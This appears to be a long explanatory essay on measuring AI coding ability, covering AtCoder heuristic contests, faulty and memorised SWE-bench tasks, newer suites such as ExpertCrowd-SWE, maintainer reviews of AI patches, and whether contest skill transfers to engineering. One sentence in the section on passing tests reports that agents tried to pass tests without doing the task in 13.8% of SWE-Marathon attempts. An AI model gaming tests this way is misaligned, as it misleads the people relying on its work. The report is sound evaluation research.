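In a heuristic contest, contestants all work on one optimisation problem that nobody can solve perfectly, and they are ranked by score. In one AtCoder problem, their programs must choose 50 of 1,000 food-delivery orders and plan the shortest route they can to complete them. The roughly 10^200 combinations are far too many to check. Contestants write a program that finds a decent route, then test it, look for weaknesses and improve it until time runs out. Engineers do similar work when they make a program faster or a delivery schedule cheaper.

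*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) is a benchmark built from 40 past AtCoder heuristic contests. An AI system gets the problem statement, a tool that scores its program on test inputs and another that draws what the program does. It can revise the program any number of times before submitting a final version, which the benchmark scores on hidden inputs. The system's rank among the original contestants is then converted into a "performance" figure on a scale like that of a rating. The human average was 1,260.

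OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 841 when it gave a single answer, with a few chances to fix errors. When it could spend four hours testing and revising, it averaged 1,520, which put it in the top 22% of contestants. In one contest that the researchers followed closely, its program grew longer and its score rose over the four hours, much as a person's would. But it wrote more than 100 versions per contest, while a person writes perhaps a dozen in the same time.

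Making many attempts helps an AI system less when human contestants have longer to think. AtCoder's short contests last about four hours and its long ones a week or two. o4-mini averaged 1,677 on the short contests and 1,307 on the long ones. Imajuku and colleagues built a specialised system, ALE-Agent, which explored many lines of improvement at once and wrote about 1,000 programs per contest. On a ten-problem subset, it averaged 2,285 on short contests and 1,474 on long ones.

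ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, was good at simulated annealing, a standard technique that makes random changes to a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It was weaker at tasks closer to everyday engineering. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, misjudged how long its code would take to run and kept polishing parts that barely affected the score. It also had trouble designing algorithms by observing how a program behaved in experiments.

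These results date from the first half of 2025, and AI systems improved quickly afterwards. At that year's AtCoder heuristic final, an OpenAI model ran on its own for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists and came second to Dębiak. In December 2025, a newer version of ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. Sakana AI reports that the agent made 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google, costing about $1,300 in total.

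Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good solution seemed to need insight from experiments. He saw in the logs that ALE-Agent had tried a vast number of variations and found a form of simulated annealing he hadn't anticipated, though people still did better on the part that needed insight. The win was ALE-Agent's first in many attempts, and its results across all contests placed it only 66th among active contestants.

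The 2026 heuristic final lasted two days. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, and the final ranking used new inputs, so nobody could win by tuning a program to the inputs used for the provisional ranking. Understanding AI reports that the organisers chose a problem meant to favour humans, but OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. AI's advantage therefore no longer depends on a four-hour limit, though two days is much shorter than the contests where ALE-Agent did worst.

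Even a long heuristic contest leaves out much of an engineer's job. The contestant writes one program from scratch and can judge each change by a single score. A change that makes an existing product faster may still make it worse if it breaks another feature or if colleagues can't maintain the code.

### Why these methods worked so well on contests

Contest organisers have published tens of thousands of problems, and a model can practise on each one as often as its developers can afford. In each step of NVIDIA's reinforcement learning, the smaller model made 1,024 attempts at 64 problems. But fewer problems are suitable for this training than the totals suggest. Only 3,219 of NVIDIA's 22,000 problems had tests that were reliable and fast enough.

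Quick automatic marking depends on the work people have already put into the tests. Li and colleagues found that 62% of the programs that passed the tests in their original data were wrong, so a model rewarded for passing those tests would often have been rewarded for mistakes. Extra generated tests cut the share to 4%. In *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that automatically generated tests caught 89.9% of the wrong programs they had collected, and they recruited 67 experienced contestants to write tests that would catch the rest.

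Contest problem statements also contain all the context needed to solve them, and OpenAI's models worked from the same PDF as the ICPC teams. A system can therefore give every problem to hundreds of copies of a model at once, without any of them needing to ask a question. The complete statement also lets a model check its own work. o3 did this by comparing its solution with a slow program that was easy to get right, a check the Django developers did not have.

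## What task suites drawn from real codebases measure

A codebase task suite is a benchmark whose tasks are changes to real software projects. It keeps part of what the Django developers faced, a large existing codebase and an incomplete description of what is wrong with it, but a program can still grade the solutions, usually by running tests.

### One task from report to verdict

Sphinx is a tool that builds documentation pages from comments in Python code. A user reported that one of its extensions formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The Sphinx developers fixed the bug, and Jimenez and colleagues turned their fix into a SWE-bench task.

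The model receives the bug report and the whole project as it was just before the fix. This report was unusually helpful because it included an excerpt of the suspect code and examples that reproduced the bug. An agent would typically search the project for the function that handles "Other Parameters", read the code around it, run an example to see the bug, edit the function and run the project's existing tests. It then submits a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

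The benchmark applies the agent's patch to the snapshot of the codebase and runs tests the agent has never seen. Some of these tests check the fix itself, and a median of 51 per task check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such work. It had no tools, but they gave it the file that needed editing, so it didn't have to search for it. SWE-Llama changed the right function but wrote it as if the setting were always on. The developers' fix checks the setting first, as a neighbouring function already did. SWE-Llama's version failed a hidden test that builds a page with the setting off.

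The fix requires checking how the rest of the project handles the same setting, rather than devising a clever algorithm. Contest problems don't test that kind of checking because they have no surrounding codebase.

SWE-bench tasks also require finding the fault, which contest problems do not. The average SWE-bench project has about 3,000 files, and the average accepted fix changes 33 lines, or one in every 13,000. In the 2023 experiments, a keyword search chose which files the models received, and in almost half of the tasks it found none of the right ones. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks with this search, 4.8% when given the right files, and 5.9% when most of the code far from the fix was also hidden. The search was therefore an obstacle, but Claude 2 still failed more than nine tasks in ten when it had the right files.

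Tasks differ a lot in how much searching they need. The Django bug that allowed a line break at the end of a username is a SWE-bench task, and the bug report included the fix. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judges that the most widely used version of the suite mainly tests the ability to fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects. A benchmark that supplies a single working installation doesn't test the kind of investigation that the SQLite fault required.

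Because a program grades the work, developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, as they do with contest problems. Good tasks are harder to find, though. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) started with about 580,000 changes from public projects. They used a model to work out how to install each project, ran its tests three times to remove unstable ones, and had three models judge whether each description was clear enough. This left 32,079 tasks.

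### Faulty tasks and memorised answers

In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, and published the 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely reported scores on it when they released a model. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the unsolved tasks were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers.

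OpenAI looked for faults in the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a Python code checker, import a function named `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. A report about SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but the developers had fixed three at once and the tests check all three.

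About 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite, are faulty. A model that solved every fair task and no faulty one would therefore score about 84%, only about 3 points above 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them has tests that depend on a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

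OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, over 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the answers, and for the worst cases another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the exact fix or the wording of the description for some tasks. Given only the ID of the username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern. OpenAI published examples but no count, so its evidence shows that all three models had seen some answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

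Other researchers have come closer to measuring the effect. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, found that models reproduce the accepted SWE-bench fixes far more often than similar code from outside the benchmark. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked two Claude models to name the files that needed editing, given only the bug report. The models were six times better at this on SWE-bench Verified than on two other collections of bugs from popular Python projects.

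In the most informative experiment, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the software did. It reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop. The agents also took extra steps, more than 80% of which they spent finding their way around the code.

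Odd names could make any project harder to work on, so Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks newer than the models. Scores on those tasks did not fall, but the agents needed more effort, so some of the extra searching must come from the disguise rather than the loss of remembered details.

A drop of 6 to 14 points is a rough estimate of how much familiarity raises scores, at least for these models, most of which were smaller versions of their developers' best models. Familiarity isn't the same as cheating, since someone who has worked on Django for years also finds faults in it faster than a newcomer. But a company whose code has never been public can't expect a model to have that advantage.

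### The suites that replaced it

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including business software, and some of the tasks are kept private. A professional might need hours or days for one task. The task descriptions list requirements and the names that the tests expect, which should prevent failures like the one in the Pylint task. Widely used models scored below 45% when the suite came out.

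On the 731 public tasks, the best score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Some tests still reject correct solutions, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. If 30% is right, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memorization could have contributed.

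SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro use changes that developers had already made for other purposes, along with the tests they wrote to check those changes. DeepSWE, which Huang, Lee and colleagues released in July 2026, has 113 new tasks in 91 projects, with tests written for the benchmark. Terminal-Bench, by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, also uses original tasks, which an agent does at a command line. These tasks cover other fields besides software engineering, so a Terminal-Bench score is a less specific measure of work on large codebases.

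*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) reports that the strongest agents now have nearly equal scores at the top of these newer leaderboards too. In early October 2026, two small models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, with all four between 71.4% and 72.3%. The suite could no longer rank these four models, even though each had missed more than a quarter of the available points.

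### ExpertCrowd-SWE

Toptal, a company with a network of freelance engineers, built ExpertCrowd-SWE to separate the leading models again. It has 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. Engineers who know the codebase write the tasks, and they may not use a bug that somebody has already fixed in public. For each task, the engineer writes a ticket that describes what to change but not how, and a private solution to prove that the task is possible. The median ticket has 148 words and the median solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of 33 lines in SWE-bench.

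Vrdoljak and colleagues wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning, not from missing information. A task may require an agent to discover an unwritten convention, but only one it can find by reading the code. The agent works offline in a copy of the project and can't read the project's later history. Toptal has published 24 of the tasks and keeps the other 76 private.

The marking is more elaborate than a single pass or fail. Each task has a median of ten criteria, with weights w_i that add up to 1, and the agent's change earns a score c_i between 0 and 1 on each. Authors can also set two stricter kinds of rule. A "blocker" is an essential criterion, and failing it caps the score at some level κ, such as 0.60. A "gate" is a condition that a maintainer would never bargain over, such as leaving the project's own tests alone. The score of one attempt is

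- 0, if it fails any gate;
- the smaller of Σ w_i c_i and κ, if it passes the gates but fails a blocker;
- Σ w_i c_i, otherwise.

An attempt that earns 0.85 on its criteria but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60 therefore scores 0.60.

Toptal also tests the marking program. The author's solution must score exactly 1, and both the untouched project and a change that only adds a comment must score 0. For 35 tasks, the marking program must also accept a different correct solution, and for 30 it must reject a patch that cheats, for example by disabling the feature under test. These checks target the faults that OpenAI found in the older suites.

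Seven models attempted every task five times in October 2026, apart from one task on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid attempt.

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full marks | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
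| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The average score is easy to mistake for a completion rate. Claude Opus 5.5 earned about two-thirds of the available marks, but it completed a task in only about a quarter of its attempts, and it succeeded on every attempt at only nine tasks. The 47 tasks it completed at least once matter to someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, but the last column, where GPT-6 Astra does better, matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

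Toptal selected tasks that leading models found hard, so none of these figures is the share of ordinary engineering work that a model can do. The scores may also be slightly too high for some models, because when an attempt ran out of steps or hit its output limit, Toptal discarded it and ran another instead of counting a failure. This happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

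Even the order of the models depends on the suite. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was within a point of the leader on DeepSWE, but got less than half the leader's score here. The two suites differ in their tasks, their marking and the tools they give agents, so it's hard to say which difference matters. The order can also reverse on individual tasks. On one that involved cancelling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

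### From passing the tests to finishing the job

Tests can miss mistakes as well as reject good work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 19.78% failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Agents also sometimes try to pass the tests without doing the task, as they did in 13.8% of attempts on the very long tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026).

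A project can also reject a patch that is correct. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared automatic and human marking of the same work. METR chose 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points).

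METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches, and none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

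Apart from the first row, patches that passed had about as many problems as patches that failed, though four patches are too few to be sure. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch fit to merge, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished. METR's researchers were not maintainers of the two projects, and both projects have stricter standards than much commercial software.

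In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 bug reports. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, without knowing who or what had written each one.

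They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed. Some didn't fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was notably worse on code quality than the Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in quality.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, even though the projects had originally merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

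The agents also had only one try, whereas a person would normally revise the patch after reading the reviewer's comments. Django's reviewer wanted one more test case for the username fix, which an agent could probably add. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the problems, and doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a basic limit on the models' abilities. But the study was also lenient in some ways. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been a problem in nearly every patch in the earlier study, and the human fixes for these bugs changed only about 17 lines on average.

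The blockers and gates in ExpertCrowd-SWE reflect some of the maintainers' standards. They lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 3.7 points, usually because a patch that did well on other criteria lacked something essential. But automatic checks account for more than 99% of the marks, so code that works but is unpleasant to maintain could score well.

If the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is widening, forecasts based on test scores will overstate progress more each year. In METR's data, acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for a widening gap is weak, though, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be quite different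 for the models of late 2026.

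## Whether skill at contests carries over to engineering

OpenAI's models win algorithm contests and also score near the top on suites of codebase tasks. Practice on contest problems may have made them better engineers, or OpenAI may have trained them for both kinds of work. Comparing many models can show whether the two abilities usually go together. Researchers have to train a model on one kind of task and test it on the other to learn whether one ability produces the other. Data on people can show whether contest winners make good engineers, but only after accounting for how employers chose whom to hire.

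### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on each of about 15 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

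A general capability factor is a single underlying quantity that accounts for most of this correlation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for one with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation in the data. That sum captured about half of the variation. The largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, at 0.30 for a set of hard science questions, 0.28 for a set of mathematics contest problems and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Few models had scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

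The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a number for its general capability. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

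WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in slope:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. If a new model scores 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, both results correspond to an ECI of 150. If it scores 59% and 48%, they correspond to 150 and 145, and the estimate falls in between. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

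Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo-style ratings, such as Codeforces ratings, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The index therefore provides no direct evidence about contest ratings. The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Epoch AI calls "over-simplified" in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, accepts that such an index ranks models roughly correctly, but argues that the distances between them depend on the choice of formula. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. Contest results have a similar problem. If one model beats another on Codeforces 99.9% of the time, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but as Lewis points out, that doesn't make it 1,000 times better at coding.

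### Why a shared trend is weak evidence

Suppose a company releases one model a year. One team improves the model's contest skill, another improves its bug fixing, and the teams share no work. Over five releases, the contest scores are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the bug-fixing scores are 5%, 20%, 45%, 60% and 85%. The five models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1. But bug fixing would improve just as fast if the company closed the contest team.

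Real benchmark data have this weakness too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. One benchmark in the comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Newer models were also usually trained with more computing power. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would remove much of this effect but leave few models to compare.

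Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a model has one underlying ability, and anything that improves it improves everything the model does. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. AI's history includes examples of both. Language models trained on general web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, could only play go.

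If contest and engineering skill share an underlying ability, a jump in a model's contest rating would suggest that its engineering had improved too. If they are correlated only because developers have invested in both, the jump would suggest this only when the developer had also invested in engineering. A forecaster who relies on the correlation is therefore partly assuming that developers will keep spending on both.

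### What remains after removing the general factor

Epoch AI also looked for patterns that the general factor didn't explain, and found one that was borderline significant. Some models did better than their general level on agent tasks, such as operating a computer or working in a simulated company, and worse on vision tests and the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o4-mini.

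Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. But the pattern doesn't distinguish skill at contests from skill at engineering, because neither SWE-bench Verified nor any programming contest benchmark is among the benchmarks that weigh most heavily in it.

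Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude were above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one index point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The comparison uses a separate index for each subject. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, each index keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates every model's capability from that subject's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. The indices can't show whether AI has improved faster at software than at mathematics, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

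*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four. SWE-Bench Pro helps define the one for agent work, and FrontierMath helps define the one for scientific knowledge and reasoning. The four-part version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. However, the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of four capabilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. Agentic and mathematical strength probably differ, but it's hard to tell by how much with so few results.

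### Training on one task and testing on another

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether training on one kind of programming improves another. Most of the team works at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They took seven public models that other groups had trained further on SWE-bench-style tasks and compared each with the model it started from.

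Django supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the extra training had made the models better engineers, they should have improved at other work on Django too. Shibaev and colleagues built three tests from one version of the project:

- In the generation test, the model writes the missing body of a function from a description of what it should do.
- In the completion test, the model sees the first half of a function and writes the rest.
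- In the repair test, the model gets a file with one broken function and the resulting error messages, and must find and fix the function.

The first three tests used the same 359 functions, which had a median length of four lines, and Django's own test suite checked the answers. The fourth used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained algorithm problems. In all four tests, the models had one attempt at each task and no agent tools. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points.

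| Further-trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
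| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 28 other results, 18 fell and 10 rose. Six of the seven models improved at generation, each by less than five points, and only two improved on LiveCodeBench. Each problem was attempted only once, and three points on LiveCodeBench is only about ten problems, so small changes mean little. The training probably had little effect on contest skill for most of the models.

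Some of the large drops in score come from the format of the answers. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in agent-style tags, so the grading program couldn't run it. Across the three Django tests, format and parsing errors caused 47% of the cases that the original model got right and the further-trained model got wrong, and errors in the code itself caused the rest.

Shibaev and colleagues also trained two of the original models, one small and one larger, on each Django task separately. Scores on the practised task rose by 5 to 23 points, but 13 of the 18 results on other tests fell. For example, training the larger model to complete functions raised its completion score by 14.5 points and its generation score by only 2, and lowered its repair score by 22.8. Practice at one task helped less with the others than one might expect, given that all three use the same codebase and programming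 language.

The result changed when models could use tools. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran some of the models as agents on the generation task, with ten steps to look through the project and write the function. The original 32-billion-parameter model solved 8.6% of the tasks, and SWE-agent-LM-32B, which another group had trained from it, solved 39.6%. In the smaller pair, the original model solved 0% and the trained one 24.5%. The training had taught the models to work as agents, and that skill carried over to a different task.

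With 75 steps instead of ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 63.5%, still slightly less than the 66.6% it solved in a single reply without tools. Shibaev and colleagues see this as further evidence against transfer. But the prompt for the single reply already contained the right file and marked the gap in it. The Django developers who traced the SQLite fault had no such help, so the main tests probably underestimate what the training taught.

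The models are also much smaller and older than today's best, and their training was narrow, whereas leading companies train models on many kinds of task together. Skills learned through reinforcement learning may carry over better than those learned by imitation. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes an earlier project, SWE-RL, that applied reinforcement learning to records of software changes and improved a model's results on reasoning tasks as well as software engineering. DeepSWE-Preview (a model, not the task suite called DeepSWE) was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it was the only one of the seven to improve on three of the four other tests. These are only two examples, but they are a reason not to assume that the JetBrains results apply to today's strongest models.

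The reverse experiment, training a model only on contest problems and then testing it on large codebases, would be more relevant to contest ratings. No one seems to have published one. NVIDIA's olympiad models would be good candidates because NVIDIA has versions from before and after contest training.

The JetBrains data include two original models with very different contest skill. Qwen3-32B scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, while the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.2%.

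| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 28.2% | 61.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Generation | 64.1% | 67.4% |
| Completion | 60.2% | 43.5% |
| Repair | 47.4% | 46.8% |

The model with the higher LiveCodeBench score did better on SWE-bench Verified and generation, but worse on completion and, narrowly, repair. A model can therefore score twice as high on contest problems without being better at some other programming tasks. The two models differ in much more than contest training, so this comparison can't show what caused these results.

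### Contest winners at Google

Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said that when the company tried to predict which employees would do well, winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in *Berksons paradox*, 2015). He suggested that this might be because contest winners were used to producing a solution quickly and moving on.

Another explanation is that Google could study only the people it had hired. Suppose there are 400 programmers: 100 are strong at both contests and engineering, 100 only at contests, 100 only at engineering, and 100 at neither. A company hires everyone except the last group.

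| | Strong engineers | Weak engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at contests | 100, all hired | 100, all hired |
| Weak at contests | 100, all hired | 100, none hired |

Among all 400 programmers, contest skill is unrelated to engineering skill, because half of both the strong and the weak contestants are good engineers. Among the 300 employees, half of those strong at contests are good engineers, compared with all of those weak at contests, who could only have been hired for their engineering. The correlation between the two skills among employees is therefore −0.5, and a company that studied only its own staff would conclude that contest skill was a sign of weaker engineering.

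Hiring can even make a positive relationship between contest skill and engineering skill look negative among employees. Suppose 150 of the 400 programmers are strong at both, 150 are weak at both, 50 are strong only at contests, and 50 are strong only at engineering. Then 75% of the contest-strong programmers are good engineers, compared with 25% of the contest-weak. After the same hiring rule, 75% of the contest-strong employees are good engineers, compared with 100% of the contest-weak.

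The correlation between contest skill and job ability among a company's employees depends on how the company hires. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulates hiring from applicants for whom the two have a slight positive correlation. When the simulated company judged job ability perfectly, the correlation among those it hired was almost 0.2. When it gave contests too much weight, the correlation became negative.

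Google may well have overvalued contests when hiring in the early 2000s, as Furrow (2017) argues in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*. Furrow, who later led engineering for Google's own contest, Code Jam, recalls getting an internship at the company after one phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result.

Furrow also criticises the study itself, which dates from the middle of that decade. It recorded whether employees had taken part in contests, not how well they had done, so the winner of a major tournament counted the same as someone who lost in a regional round. Its statistical method also combined many overlapping facts about each person, which makes the weight on any one of them hard to interpret. Furrow acknowledges that some of this account is hearsay.

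Norvig has since written that the correlation appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. That removes the evidence that contest winners are worse engineers, but contest skill could still matter, because selective hiring could also hide a positive relationship. To find out, Google would have had to hire some applicants it would normally reject.

Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) may show selection changing a relationship in real data. Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and measured how AI-assisted their practice looked, treating more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections as signs of AI use. After ChatGPT's release, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller among ordinary users. The relationship was weaker and not statistically significant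 among users who had reached the ICPC or the IOI, whose qualifying rounds ban AI. Yao suggests that those rounds exclude people who let AI do their practice for them. The study examines how people practise, so it provides no evidence about their engineering.

Other data link contest records to careers, but not to the quality of people's work. In *From Code to Career*, Akib, Muhammed and colleagues (2025) used the contest records of 625 Codeforces users to predict which of four job levels they had reached, and were right 88.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common level would have been right 53% of the time. Employers often set algorithm problems in interviews, so contest practice can help someone get a job without making them better at it. The records also include how long each person had been active on the site, which may partly reflect their age and experience.

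*Why the tails come apart* explains that people at the very top on one measure are usually not at the very top on a related one, so the best contestants need not be the best engineers, even if the two skills are positively correlated. Suppose both skills follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. People three standard deviations above the mean at contests, roughly one person in 740, would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean at engineering, which is about the top 7%.

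A correlation between contest results and engineering skill in humans is an even less reliable guide for AI. People who win contests have often also studied computer science, worked on projects with others and read a lot of other people's code, all of which could help them as engineers. But a developer can raise a model's contest rating with training that includes none of this.

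## Measuring AI by the length of task it can finish

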